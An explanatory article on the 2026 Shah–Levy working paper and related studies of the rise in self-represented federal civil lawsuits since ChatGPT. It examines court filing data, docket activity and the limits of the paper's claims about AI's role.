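# The MIT-USC study of AI and self-represented lawsuits in US federal courts

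## Suing in federal court without a lawyer

In the United States a person may sue without a lawyer, or pro se (Latin for "for oneself"). In March 2026 two doctoral students, Anand Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California, released a working paper, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), on what has happened to such lawsuits since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They reported that the number of federal civil lawsuits by people without lawyers has nearly doubled, that these cases now generate more court activity in their first six months, and that 18% of the complaints in a sample from early 2026 contained text that detection software classed as AI-generated. The draft reached a wide audience in late May, before any peer review, through The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence Floods Court Dockets with Home-Brewed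 Lawsuits* (2026) and, two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026). Shah and Levy call their evidence descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Evidence that lawsuits have increased and that some were written with AI does not by itself show that AI caused the increase or that the people who sue benefit.

### Which disputes belong in federal court

State courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation, according to Shah and Levy, including divorces, evictions, unpaid debts, car accidents, and broken contracts. Raw counts suggest that the share is even higher. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, according to National Center for State Courts figures in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. The 94 federal district courts, the trial courts of the federal system, receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year,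 according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

A private plaintiff (the person who sues) can bring two main kinds of case in federal court. One is a claim under federal law, such as one over job discrimination, police misconduct or an error on a credit report. The other is a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000. A tenant's suit to recover a deposit from a landlord in the same town is neither, so a federal judge must dismiss it even if the landlord never objects.

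Shah and Levy consider federal court the hardest place to sue without a lawyer because filing costs more, the opening document must meet stricter requirements and the stakes are often higher. They infer from these barriers that AI's effect on state courts is probably larger. This is a guess, and the share of people representing themselves could instead rise less in state courts, because in many of them most people already had no lawyer, which leaves less room for an increase.

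### From complaint to judgment

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states why the court has jurisdiction, what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. The federal judiciary publishes fill-in complaint forms for several common kinds of case, but plaintiffs may write their own instead.

Filing cost $405 at the time of the March 2026 draft, about double the median fee in state courts, although the largest states, including California and Florida, charge similar amounts. A plaintiff who cannot afford the fee can ask to proceed in forma pauperis ("in the manner of a pauper") by submitting a sworn statement of income and property. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff pays nothing up front, and court officers deliver the complaint to the defendant. The statute that allows this waiver also requires the judge to dismiss the case if they find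 it frivolous or legally insufficient, and judges often check for this before the defendant learns of the lawsuit.

Otherwise the plaintiff has 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant, who normally has 21 days to respond (60 for the federal government). Many defendants respond with a motion to dismiss, usually arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. The plaintiff files an opposition, the defendant files a reply, and the judge rules, often without a hearing. A judge who grants the motion may let the plaintiff file an amended complaint, and the exchange can then repeat.

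A case that survives moves on to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. After that, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence is too one-sided to need a trial. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 1% of cases with lawyers on both sides reached trial, and half that share did where the plaintiff had no lawyer. The parties can settle at any stage. They usually keep the terms private, so the court record shows that a case settled but seldom for how much.

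People without a lawyer face most of the risk near the start, in the complaint. Federal courts once required a complaint to do little more than tell the defendant what the dispute was about. Lawyers call this notice pleading, and most state courts still accept it. Two Supreme Court decisions raised the federal standard.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete. Each company had stayed out of the others' territory, but the customers had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make its claim plausible, and that this one did not because independent business decisions explained the same conduct just as well.

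In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this test to every federal civil case. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom federal agents had detained after the September 11 attacks, alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director had approved harsh detention based on religion and national origin. The Court ruled against him 5–4 and told judges to work in two steps. They first set aside any statement that merely asserts a legal conclusion, then assume the remaining factual claims are true and decide whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable.

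A plaintiff who writes only "my employer fired me because of my race" has stated a conclusion. If the plaintiff adds that a supervisor used a slur the week before, and that a white colleague with the same attendance record kept his job, a judge has facts from which to infer discrimination. This is difficult for a layperson because knowing which facts matter requires knowing some law.

Judges must make allowances for this. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), which concerned a complaint that an Illinois prisoner had written himself, the Supreme Court held such documents to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". It repeated the rule in 2007, two weeks after *Twombly*. In practice, a judge will overlook technical defects and look for a valid claim even if the plaintiff has mislabeled it. But the judge will not supply missing facts, and deadlines still apply. Reading complaints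 this generously also takes time. Shah and Levy point out that judges and their staff screen these complaints for frivolousness, work out what deficient ones mean and explain procedure, work that a plaintiff's lawyer would otherwise have done.

### Self-representation before AI

The right to represent oneself in federal court comes from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which became law one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states.

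People without lawyers bring about a third of all new federal civil suits and appeals, according to the ABA Journal report, and prisoners file most of these cases. Around nine in ten prisoner cases proceed without a lawyer. They typically challenge a conviction or prison conditions, and separate rules govern many of them. Researchers studying how ordinary people use the courts therefore leave prisoners out. Shah and Levy use "pro se share" to mean the percentage of non-prisoner federal civil cases in which a party on either side has no lawyer.

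Shah and Levy take their historical baseline from Gough and Taylor Poppe (2020), who found that this share averaged a little over 11% from 1999 to 2018, with no statistically significant trend. Plaintiffs without lawyers made up most of it, at 9% to 10% of cases. The share did rise from 9.9% in 2006 to 13.8% in 2012 before falling again, so Shah and Levy overstate its stability when they describe it as unperturbed by the Great Recession.

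The rate also varies widely by type of lawsuit. A third of civil rights cases outside employment had at least one party without a lawyer, compared with 2% of product liability cases, where the prospect of large damages attracts lawyers who work for a share of the winnings.

A commonly cited figure is that these plaintiffs lost 96% of the time, and ABA Journal repeated it in its coverage of the new study. It comes from a 2018 analysis of non-prisoner cases from 1998 to 2017 by Mitchell Levy (not the Levy of the 2026 paper). The analysis counted only cases that ended in ways that commonly produce a final judgment, such as a verdict, a default or a ruling on a motion. It excluded settlements, voluntary withdrawals, dismissals for lack of jurisdiction and cases that the plaintiff abandoned. Among the remaining cases, plaintiffs without a lawyer won 3% and defendants won 82%, while the records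 showed no single winner in the other 15%. If that last group is also excluded, defendants won about 96% of the cases.

The 96% figure is better read as the loss rate among cases that reached a recorded judgment for one side. It excludes plaintiffs who settled for a decent sum and those who sued in the wrong court. The record is still dismal compared with cases in which both sides had lawyers, where plaintiffs won 51% of such judgments.

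Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings turn down weak cases, and some of the people they turn down sue alone, so the gap between 4% and 51% doesn't isolate the effect of having a lawyer. An experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2013), which Shah and Levy cite, comes closer. It compared tenants facing eviction who received limited legal help with tenants who also had a lawyer to represent them. About a third of the first group kept their homes, compared with about two-thirds of the second. But eviction cases are very different from federal civil rights suits, so the size of the effect may not be the same there.

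By 2011 nearly all federal districts offered people without lawyers some kind of help, such as handbooks, standard forms or staff who could explain procedure. Mitchell Levy found that plaintiffs without lawyers won no more often in districts that offered particular services than in districts that did not, although clerks and chief judges thought the services worked. The services may have made the process quicker or more humane, which win rates would not measure.

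### The justice gap

Most people who go to court alone would prefer to have a lawyer. Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer get one at public expense, but people in civil cases generally have no such right, even when they could lose their home or custody of a child. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which Congress set up in 1974 to fund civil legal aid, uses the term "justice gap" for the difference between the help low-income Americans need with civil legal problems and the help that existing resources can provide.

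Its best-known estimate is that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected their lives. The estimate comes from a late-2021 survey of 2,003 adults in households at or below 125% of the federal poverty line. A problem counted as substantial if respondents said it had affected them very much or severely. Respondents sought legal help for only a quarter of these problems, so the 92% includes many for which they never sought it. Of those who had not sought help for some problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

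The gap also affects people who are not poor. The same measure was 78% among people with incomes of at least four times the poverty line. The court records don't include income, and a person who sues without a lawyer may be well above the poverty line and still unable to find or afford one. The survey covers housing, family, health care and other basic needs, and many of those problems belong in state court or never needed a court at all, so the 92% does not measure how many federal lawsuits are waiting to be filed.

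### Where the numbers come from

The federal court system records each civil case's district, when it was filed, when and how it ended, and whether the plaintiff, the defendant or both lacked a lawyer. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, publishes these records case by case in its Integrated Database, and the Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes yearly totals. Courts record whether each side has a lawyer at filing, so a plaintiff who hires one two months later still counts as pro se. The totals follow the federal fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

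Each case also has a nature-of-suit code, a subject label from a list of roughly 80 categories. For example, code 440 covers civil rights, 442 employment discrimination, 220 foreclosure and 830 patents. A case gets only one code, so a suit against an employer over both discrimination and unpaid wages appears under just one of them.

PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records) is the federal courts' online system for case files. It shows each case's docket, a running list of entries that each record one event, such as a motion, a response, an order or a hearing date. The number of entries gives a fair idea of how busy a case has been, but a one-page request for more time counts the same as a sixty-page motion. Shah and Levy used dockets from the 54 district courts that supply a full feed of their entries. Those courts handle about 80% of non-prisoner pro se filings.

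Reading the documents behind the entries is harder because PACER charges users by the page. CourtListener, a free public archive, collects them through a browser extension called RECAP, which sends the archive a copy of each PACER document that a user opens. The collection therefore consists of documents that its users needed. Those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, according to Shah and Levy. Complaints by people without lawyers are scarcer in the archive than in the courts, so a random sample from CourtListener does not represent federal lawsuits as a whole.

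## How many more people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy counted new cases from the courts' own records, which cover the whole federal system, so gaps in the CourtListener archive do not affect these counts. From FY2005 to FY2022, an average of 23,210 new non-prisoner cases a year had a party without a lawyer. The number rose to 27,370 in FY2023, 31,478 in FY2024 and 41,490 in FY2025. The increase is beyond serious doubt, but its size depends on the cases counted and the earlier years used for comparison.

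### Two official sources

Shah and Levy took these yearly totals from Table C-13, a count of civil filings that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes annually. For each district, the table gives the number of cases with and without lawyers, separately for prisoners and everyone else. It does not show what a case was about or which side had no lawyer, so they got those details from the Federal Judicial Center's Integrated Database.

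Besides prisoner petitions, Shah and Levy tried to leave out mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product and the courts often gather the cases before one judge. These bulk filings reveal little about individuals who decide to sue alone. The Integrated Database flags such cases, so the researchers could drop them individually. C-13 has no flag, so there they dropped the entire Northern Florida district.

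Excluding Northern Florida changes the national totals substantially. In FY2020 the U.S. Courts table lists 217,672 non-prisoner pro se cases nationwide, and about 196,000 of them were in that district, over 1,400 times its usual number. In FY2024 the district had 23,197 of the country's 54,675 pro se cases, according to U.S. Courts, and a year later it had 298. The official national total therefore fell by 24% between FY2024 and FY2025, while the total for the rest of the country rose by 32%. The unadjusted figures show a decline in self-representation in the same year that Shah and Levy record its largest increase.

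| Fiscal year | Pro se cases, official total | Northern Florida | All other districts | Pro se share outside Northern Florida (C-13) | Pro se share in the Integrated Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31,515 | 9,193 | 22,322 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 39,408 | 12,038 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 54,675 | 23,197 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,788 | 298 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

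Both shares count a case if either side lacked a lawyer. They differ mainly because C-13 still includes mass litigation from every district except Northern Florida. Most people in mass litigation have lawyers, so including their cases lowers the pro se share. For FY2025, the C-13 total is about 247,000 cases, while Shah and Levy's figures imply about 222,000 in the Integrated Database. The difference in totals explains roughly 60% of the gap between 16.8% and 19.9%. The rest is because the database has more pro se cases than C-13 (44,144 compared with 41,490), and Shah and Levy do not explain why.

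Mass litigation probably also explains why the pro se share in C-13 fell slightly in FY2023 even though the number of pro se cases rose by 23%. Cases with lawyers rose even faster that year, by about 43,500. Nearly 26,000 of the additional cases were in New Jersey and Southern Florida, according to the U.S. Courts tables for FY2022 and FY2023, and jumps that large in single districts look like mass litigation. Without those cases, the pro se share in the Integrated Database was already rising in FY2023.

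Each share is comparable only with earlier figures from the same source. From FY2022 to FY2025, the share rose by about five percentage points in C-13 and about six in the Integrated Database. Comparing the familiar 11% baseline with the 19.9% figure would mix the two sources and make the increase look like about nine percentage points.

### What "nearly doubled" means

The FY2025 count of 41,490 is 1.79 times the average for FY2005 to FY2022 and 1.86 times the count for FY2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. The increase is smaller when measured from the years just before the pandemic. U.S. Courts recorded 26,148 non-prisoner pro se cases in FY2018 and 25,846 in FY2019, and the unadjusted FY2025 total is 1.6 times either figure. A cautious reader could therefore put the increase at 60%.

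Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in FY2015 to FY2022 to 39,167 in FY2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896, and cases with no lawyer on either side rose from 775 to 1,081. Almost all of the growth therefore came from people who chose to sue. This matters because plaintiffs can stay out of court if they find the process too hard, while defendants cannot.

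Shah and Levy calculate that non-prisoner filings of all kinds in FY2025 were 31,170 above the earlier average, and that pro se cases made up 18,280 of the additional filings, or 59%. This percentage depends much more on the baseline than the count does. From FY2022, a slow year for cases with lawyers, to FY2025, total filings rose by 55,040, and pro se cases made up 19,168 of the increase, or 35%. The percentage is lower because this increase also includes the recovery in cases with lawyers and, in C-13, a good deal of mass litigation.

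### A second count, of plaintiffs only

Another study of the same database found a similar increase. *The New Pro Se* (2026), by Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab at the University of Miami, analyzed about 2.8 million non-prisoner cases from FY2008 to FY2025. The share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 16.94% after. In the last quarter of the data, July to September 2025, it was 22.3%.

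The closeness of Cohen-Sasson's 16.94% to Shah and Levy's 16.8% is a coincidence, because the first is an average over almost three years for plaintiffs alone and the second covers one year and both sides. Averaging also hides how recent much of the growth is. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the plaintiff share was 13.06% in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, already above its long-run average, and 19.59% in the most recent four. Both studies rely on the Integrated Database, so their agreement is a check on the analysis but not on the records. If clerks in some courts misrecord who has a lawyer, both studies contain the same error.

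Shah and Levy describe the number of cases filed with lawyers as essentially flat, and in C-13 it was higher in FY2025 than in FY2022. Cohen-Sasson found a small decline, from an average of 31,654 a quarter before ChatGPT to 30,637 after it, while pro se filings rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. That increase of about 2,300 pro se cases a quarter is more than twice the drop of about 1,000 in cases with lawyers. Some of the drop came before ChatGPT, and in civil rights both kinds of case increased.

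Most of the additional plaintiffs appear to be new to the courts rather than people who dropped their lawyers. Shah and Levy favor this explanation but point out that the totals cannot prove it. Some people may have dropped their lawyers while other clients took their place, leaving the number of lawyer-filed cases unchanged.

### Nearly every state, and the odd case of Vermont

Shah and Levy checked whether the increase was confined to a few courthouses, since it might then have a local cause, such as a new self-help center. They compared each state's pro se count for FY2025 with its highest count in any single year from FY2005 to FY2022, a stricter test than comparing it with the average. The FY2025 count was higher in all but six states. When they repeated the comparison by district, 14 of the 94 fell short of their earlier peak.

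The District of Columbia more than doubled its previous record, and Middle Florida and Western Texas beat theirs by almost 90%. Others barely passed theirs, including Western Arkansas and Southern Georgia, at just over 1%. The district figures deserve some caution because the two official sources can differ widely for a single court. Shah and Levy's figures from the Integrated Database put Arizona 31% below a 2022 peak of 183 pro se cases, while the C-13 tables show a 76% increase there, from 352 cases in FY2022 to 621 in FY2025.

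Pro se filings rose far more sharply in Vermont than in any other state. Its federal court used to receive about 45 pro se cases a year, but it received 307 in FY2023, 1,121 in FY2024 and 1,018 in FY2025. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who had waited months or years for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to decide on a green card or another application. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a duty, in this case to make a decision either way. They chose Vermont because its court is small and quick, and the rules on where people can sue federal officials allowed them to file there.

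Shah and Levy traced the boom to online communities where applicants had been sharing instructions since 2023. They reproduce one guide from a Reddit forum about USCIS. Its author used Microsoft Copilot, a free AI assistant, to write the petition. "I know nothing about law," the author explained, so they paid a lawyer on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, $150 to review and polish the draft. The guide also listed the officials to name as defendants.

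This is the clearest account in either study of how people can use AI to turn a grievance into a federal case. But the guide dates from December 2024, after Vermont's busiest fiscal year had ended, so it is an example of the practice but can't have started it. The instructions may have mattered as much as the AI. An applicant who knows which order to ask for, whom to sue and which court to choose already has much of what they need to file, and could have got the rest from a template.

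Vermont has little effect on the national figures. Without it, the FY2025 pro se share in the Integrated Database would be 19.55% instead of 19.92%. The state accounts for about 5% of the national increase in pro se cases since FY2022.

### Simple and complex cases

If AI mainly helps people write documents, self-representation should grow most where a well-written complaint is a large part of the work. Shah and Levy tested this by splitting 86 nature-of-suit codes into 48 "simple" and 38 "complex" ones. They ranked the codes by how often a party had no lawyer before AI, not by how hard each area of law is, and drew the line so that about half of all cases fell on each side.

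The reasoning comes from a small economic model adapted from Gary Becker's 1965 theory of how households use their time. Suppose a lawyer costs *p* and is worth *V* to a particular person, counting both the better result they expect and the effort they save. People hire a lawyer if *V* is at least *p* and otherwise sue alone, so the pro se share is *F(p)*, the fraction of people for whom *V* is below *p*. If AI reduces the value of a lawyer by *a*, the share grows to *F(p + a)*, an increase of approximately *a* × *f(p)*, where *f(p)* is the density of people for whom a lawyer is only just worth the price.

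Under the model, past self-representation is a reasonable guide to which types of case people can manage alone, but the biggest increases won't necessarily occur in those types. The increase depends on how many people were nearly indifferent about whether to sue alone, and a case type in which half the plaintiffs already did so could have few such people left.

The sorting mostly matches common sense. The simple group includes general civil rights suits, where 51% of cases had a party without a lawyer before AI, foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes insurance disputes (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). But because the method measures how often parties went without a lawyer before AI, not how difficult the cases are, some results are strange. Antitrust counts as simple, as do medical malpractice and civil racketeering, which Shah and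 Levy elsewhere list among the claims that require specialist pleading. Car accidents and unpaid overtime count as complex, probably because lawyers are willing to take them. Consumer credit, one of the largest categories, only just counts as simple, with a pre-AI share of 9.2%, while naturalization, at 9.0%, counts as complex.

Shah and Levy checked whether the simple and complex groups differ in substance. In the simple group, 94% of cases began with a complaint that opened a new dispute, compared with 70% in the complex group. Most of the other complex cases asked a judge to review an agency's decision, such as a refusal of disability benefits. About 63% of cases in the simple group were in categories for which the judiciary publishes a fill-in complaint form, and none in the complex group were. The simple group therefore does lean toward cases where a layperson can follow a template.

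By FY2025, about 31% of simple cases and 7% of complex ones had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy conclude that the increase is concentrated in simple cases and essentially absent from complex fields such as patents and securities. They find a similar split when they raise or lower the threshold between simple and complex cases.

Measured in percentage points, the increase is concentrated in simple cases. But the paper's list of case types implies that from FY2015 to FY2022, the pro se share was about 23% in the simple group and 5% in the complex one. Those shares later rose by eight and two points respectively, so each grew by roughly a third. The docket data similarly imply, when entries per court are divided by entries per case, that by spring 2025 the number of pro se cases had increased by nearly 90% in the simple group and about 80% in the complex one. Most of the additional cases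 are simple because simple cases already made up most pro se cases. The evidence that complex cases did not follow the trend is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests, and Vermont's immigration petitions, the paper's most vivid example of AI at work, are filed under a code in the complex group.

### Which kinds of case grew

Cohen-Sasson compares figures for plaintiffs without lawyers from before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes are reported for each broad type of case instead of for simple and complex cases.

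| Type of case | Change in plaintiff pro se share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory (suits under assorted federal laws) | +8.28 |
| Civil rights | +7.44 |
| Real property | +7.23 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.23 |
| Tax | +4.67 |
| Contract | +3.28 |
| Forfeiture and penalty | +1.08 |
| Labor | +0.61 |
| Intellectual property | +0.14 |
| Social Security | −2.31 |
| Immigration | −3.73 |

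The share of cases filed without a lawyer rose from 11.23% to 19.51% in other statutory cases and from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights cases. These two types make up about 37% of the cases in the study. The change in intellectual property cases was not statistically significant, which supports Shah and Levy's point about patents better than their own split does.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile with Shah and Levy's paper. Their conclusion says that pro se cases increased most in civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals, and warns that federal agencies may be unable to keep up. They give no national figures for immigration or benefits appeals. Cohen-Sasson finds that the plaintiff share fell in both immigration and Social Security. Under Shah and Levy's own method, most Social Security appeals also fall in the complex group, where they report little change.

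The number of pro se immigration cases could have multiplied even as their share fell, if immigrants with lawyers also filed many more cases. Pro se immigration cases did multiply in Vermont. But the possibility of a national rise isn't evidence of a large one, and for Social Security there isn't even a local example like Vermont. The claim about immigration and benefits lacks support until someone publishes the number of pro se cases.

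### Employment, housing and disability suits

Several percentages quoted alongside the MIT-USC study come from other sources. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, credits two of them to law firms. Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, found a 49% rise in pro se (self-represented) employment suits in 2025. Seyfarth Shaw found a 69% rise in federal pro se suits under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in renting, selling and financing homes.

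Lex Machina, a litigation database owned by LexisNexis, keeps its own count of federal employment suits by calendar year. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 4,388 of these suits in 2025, up 35% from 2024, according to Global Legal Post's *US federal employment litigation jumps to seven-year high* (2026). Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* gives the longer series, with 2,052 such suits in 2021 and a rise in their share of federal employment suits from 9.7% to 16.5% over the next four years. The 35% figure is the safer one to quote for 2025 because the numbers behind it are public. All federal employment suits rose 10% that year, to 26,635, and suits by plaintiffs without lawyers made up nearly half of the increase.

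The housing figure is based on fewer cases. Vu (2025) reported that Seyfarth Shaw's search of Lex Machina found 421 pro se fair housing suits in all of 2024 and 531 in the first nine months of 2025. The 69% increase compares monthly averages. Lex Machina's full-year total is consistent with that increase. LexisNexis (2026) counted more than 1,250 fair housing suits in 2025, with or without lawyers, about 40% more than in 2024, and attributed most of the growth to people without lawyers. If the pace Vu reported continued through December, pro se suits would account for about 80% of the growth.

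Vu also counted pro se suits under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires businesses open to the public to be accessible. There were 1,774 in 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, a 40% rise in the monthly average. Shah and Levy classify non-employment disability suits as complex, so this is another large increase where their theory predicted little change.

### After September 2025

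The latest C-13 table still covers FY2025, although FY2026 ended on 30 September 2026. The figures available for later months combine people with and without lawyers. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* reports 339,892 civil filings, including prisoner cases, in the year to 31 March 2026, 12% more than in FY2025. Growth had not slowed by the end of that period. Filings in March 2026 were 27.9% higher than in March 2025, according to *Civil Filings for March 2026* from TRAC, a center that analyzes federal records case by case.

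Immigration detention has produced a wave of habeas corpus petitions, in which a detainee asks a judge to rule on whether the detention is lawful, so this growth should not be attributed to AI or self-representation. The petitions could also distort the pro se figures, because Shah and Levy's list of non-prisoner case types includes petitions by immigration detainees, and before AI more than half of those had a party without a lawyer. A higher pro se count for FY2026 might therefore reflect detention policy unless researchers separate these petitions out.

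Scott Varholak, the chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court, expects civil filings there to double to 7,000 in 2026 because of habeas petitions and AI-assisted pro se suits, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). The court received 3,973 civil cases in FY2025, including 653 non-prisoner cases without a lawyer. Even if those 653 doubled, they would account for only about a fifth of the expected increase.

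## How much activity each case brings to the courts

In a count of new lawsuits, a case dismissed within weeks counts the same as one that lasts for years. To measure activity within cases, Shah and Levy obtained basic details of 46 million docket entries and matched them to the case records in the Integrated Database. They found that pro se cases now generate many more entries in their first six months than they used to, but take about as long to finish.

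### What the entries cover

When a woman sued the immigration service in Vermont in April 2025, her case had two docket entries within a minute, according to the docket-tracking site PacerMonitor (2025). They were the complaint and a notice that she was appearing without a lawyer.

Some courts announce new docket entries through a free online feed, as PACER's *How can I receive case alerts using an RSS feed?* explains. Many of these feeds are incomplete. The federal courts in Maine and Minnesota list only orders, and Northern Iowa lists only motions, according to Free Law Project's *Docket Alerts for PACER*. Maryland has no feed. Counts from such courts would miss much of what happens in a case, so Shah and Levy used only the 54 of 94 districts with full feeds. They could match 99.8% of the records in those districts.

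Shah and Levy say the 54 districts in their docket data receive about 80% of non-prisoner pro se cases, but the share calculated from their other figures is lower. The docket data work out to about 114 new pro se cases per court in the second quarter of 2025, or roughly 6,100 in total. The national total averaged about 11,000 a quarter that year, which would make the share 56%. Shah and Levy do not name the 54 courts, but Free Law Project lists 55 with full feeds. That list excludes busy courts such as Southern New York and Northern Georgia, and its courts received just under 60% of the pro se cases in the paper's district table. The docket results may therefore cover little more than half of pro se cases.

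Some entries from the last quarter of 2024 are also missing, mostly from cases with lawyers, which creates a false dip in the charts. The gap had closed by early 2025, so it does not affect comparisons that use the second quarter of that year.

### Comparing new cases with old ones

Many recent cases have not finished, which makes them hard to compare with older ones. Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with an imaginary court where half the cases take six months and half take eighteen. Cases from several years ago have all ended, and they lasted twelve months on average. Among cases that began in the first half of 2025, only the six-month ones had ended by 31 December, when the data stop. Comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that the court had become twice as fast. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the missing outcomes lie beyond the right-hand edge of the timeline.

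The solution is to observe every case for the same length of time. Shah and Levy chose a window of 180 days and dropped any case that began less than 180 days before the data stop. They then calculated the share of the remaining cases that ended within the window:

share resolved by day *t* = (cases with *R* ≥ 180 and *T* ≤ *t*) ÷ (cases with *R* ≥ 180)

Here *R* is the number of days from filing to the end of the data, *T* is the number of days the case lasted, and *t* is any day up to 180. In the imaginary court, this share would be one half by six months for both old and new cases. To measure docket activity, Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's first 180 days.

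The judiciary's published median times cover only cases that have ended, according to U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Selected Terms*, so they do not solve the problem. When filings surge, recent cases that ended quickly make up a larger share of the cases that end in a given year, and the median can fall even if no type of case is moving faster.

The fixed window covers the opening of a case but misses most discovery, summary judgment and trial. In a suit against a federal agency, the time allowed for delivering the complaint and responding to it totals 150 days, so most of the window can pass before the first response is due. Shah and Levy also measured durations over a full year, but that measure excludes every case from 2025, when they say the increase in docket activity began.

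### More entries in the first six months

Shah and Levy found that from October 2022 to June 2025, pro se cases produced 64% more docket entries per court than they had on average from the start of 2017 to September 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, the last for which the study had a full 180 days of data, the increase was 158%.

The study says these effects did not begin until 2025, but that can't be true of the total per court. If the first quarter of 2025 was no higher than the second, the nine quarters before 2025 must have averaged at least 43% above the old level for the overall increase to reach 64%. The number of cases was already rising during that time. A 2025 start is more plausible for the number of entries in each case.

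In pro se cases, that number rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, by the second quarter of 2025. In cases with lawyers, it rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Pro se cases used to have slightly less activity than cases with lawyers and now have slightly more.

The 158% increase in activity includes activity in new cases, but news coverage has reported it as an increase within cases. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* did this and concluded that the workload could be higher than the number of new cases suggests. The paper's abstract makes this mistake easy to make, because it introduces the figure with the words "intra-case activity is up".

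Shah and Levy suggest that entries rose in cases with lawyers because lawyers were using AI too. The rise could also have a cause unrelated to AI, such as clerks recording more events separately or feeds becoming more complete. If either cause raised entries in pro se cases by the same proportion, it would account for more than half of the 38% increase, leaving an increase of about 12% specific to pro se cases.

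The paper also warns of an arms race in which lawyers respond to large numbers of pro se filings by filing more themselves. The figures for cases with lawyers can't be used to test this, because the database classes a case as represented only if both sides had lawyers when it began. A better test would count lawyers' filings against self-represented opponents.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame people without lawyers for the strain on courts while glossing over the growth in cases with lawyers. The docket figures give this objection some support. If the averages from the second quarter of 2025 held for all FY2025 cases nationwide, the roughly 177,000 cases with lawyers would have produced about 760,000 extra entries, or 4.3 per case. Pro se cases would have produced about 600,000 more entries than in an average year from FY2015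 to FY2022, counting both the additional cases and the increase in entries per case. This comparison is rough, and an entry in a pro se case may well take a judge longer to deal with.

### Cases take as long as before

Shah and Levy checked the pro se cases that began in each month and found that the share resolved within 180 days has stayed within its range from FY2015 to FY2019, apart from a dip during the pandemic. The results were similar at 90 days and at a year, and for cases with lawyers. The share could have risen if AI had brought in many hopeless cases that judges dismissed quickly, or fallen if judges were overwhelmed or plaintiffs were keeping their cases going for longer.

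This doesn't rule out either effect, since faster dismissals of some cases could offset slower progress in others. The number of pro se cases ending within 180 days also roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000, which adds to the courts' workload. If new cases arrive 87% faster and each stays open as long as before, the number of open cases will eventually grow by 87% too.

### Separating more cases from busier ones

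The 87% is calculated from Shah and Levy's figures. Entries per court equal cases per court multiplied by entries per case. By the second quarter of 2025, entries per court were 2.58 times their old level and entries per case were 1.38 times theirs. Dividing 2.58 by 1.38 gives 1.87, so each court was receiving about 87% more pro se cases. That agrees well with the near doubling in the yearly counts.

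More than half of the additional entries would have appeared even if the number of entries per case had stayed at 16.9. The rest came from the increase to 23.3, which applied to the usual number of cases as well as the additional ones.

The same calculation can be done separately for the simple and complex categories, which Shah and Levy defined by how common self-representation was before AI. They do not publish the last three columns of this table, which are calculated from the other columns.

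| Pro se cases | Entries per court, before AI | Entries per court, Q2 2025 | Entries per case, before AI | Entries per case, Q2 2025 | Implied cases per court, before AI | Implied cases per court, Q2 2025 | Implied change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 802 | 2,234 | 16.4 | 24.3 | 48.9 | 91.9 | +88% |
| Complex | 227 | 413 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 21.5 | +80% |
| Both | 1,029 | 2,647 | 16.9 | 23.3 | 60.9 | 113.6 | +87% |

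The paper's text gives a 180-day window for these category figures, while a chart caption gives 90 days. 180 days is probably right, because the figures for the two categories combine to give the overall 180-day averages.

Docket entries per case grew by 48% in the simple group and 1% in the complex group. This fits Shah and Levy's description of the rise in docket activity as almost entirely confined to simple cases. However, the number of pro se cases grew almost as fast in the complex group as in the simple one.

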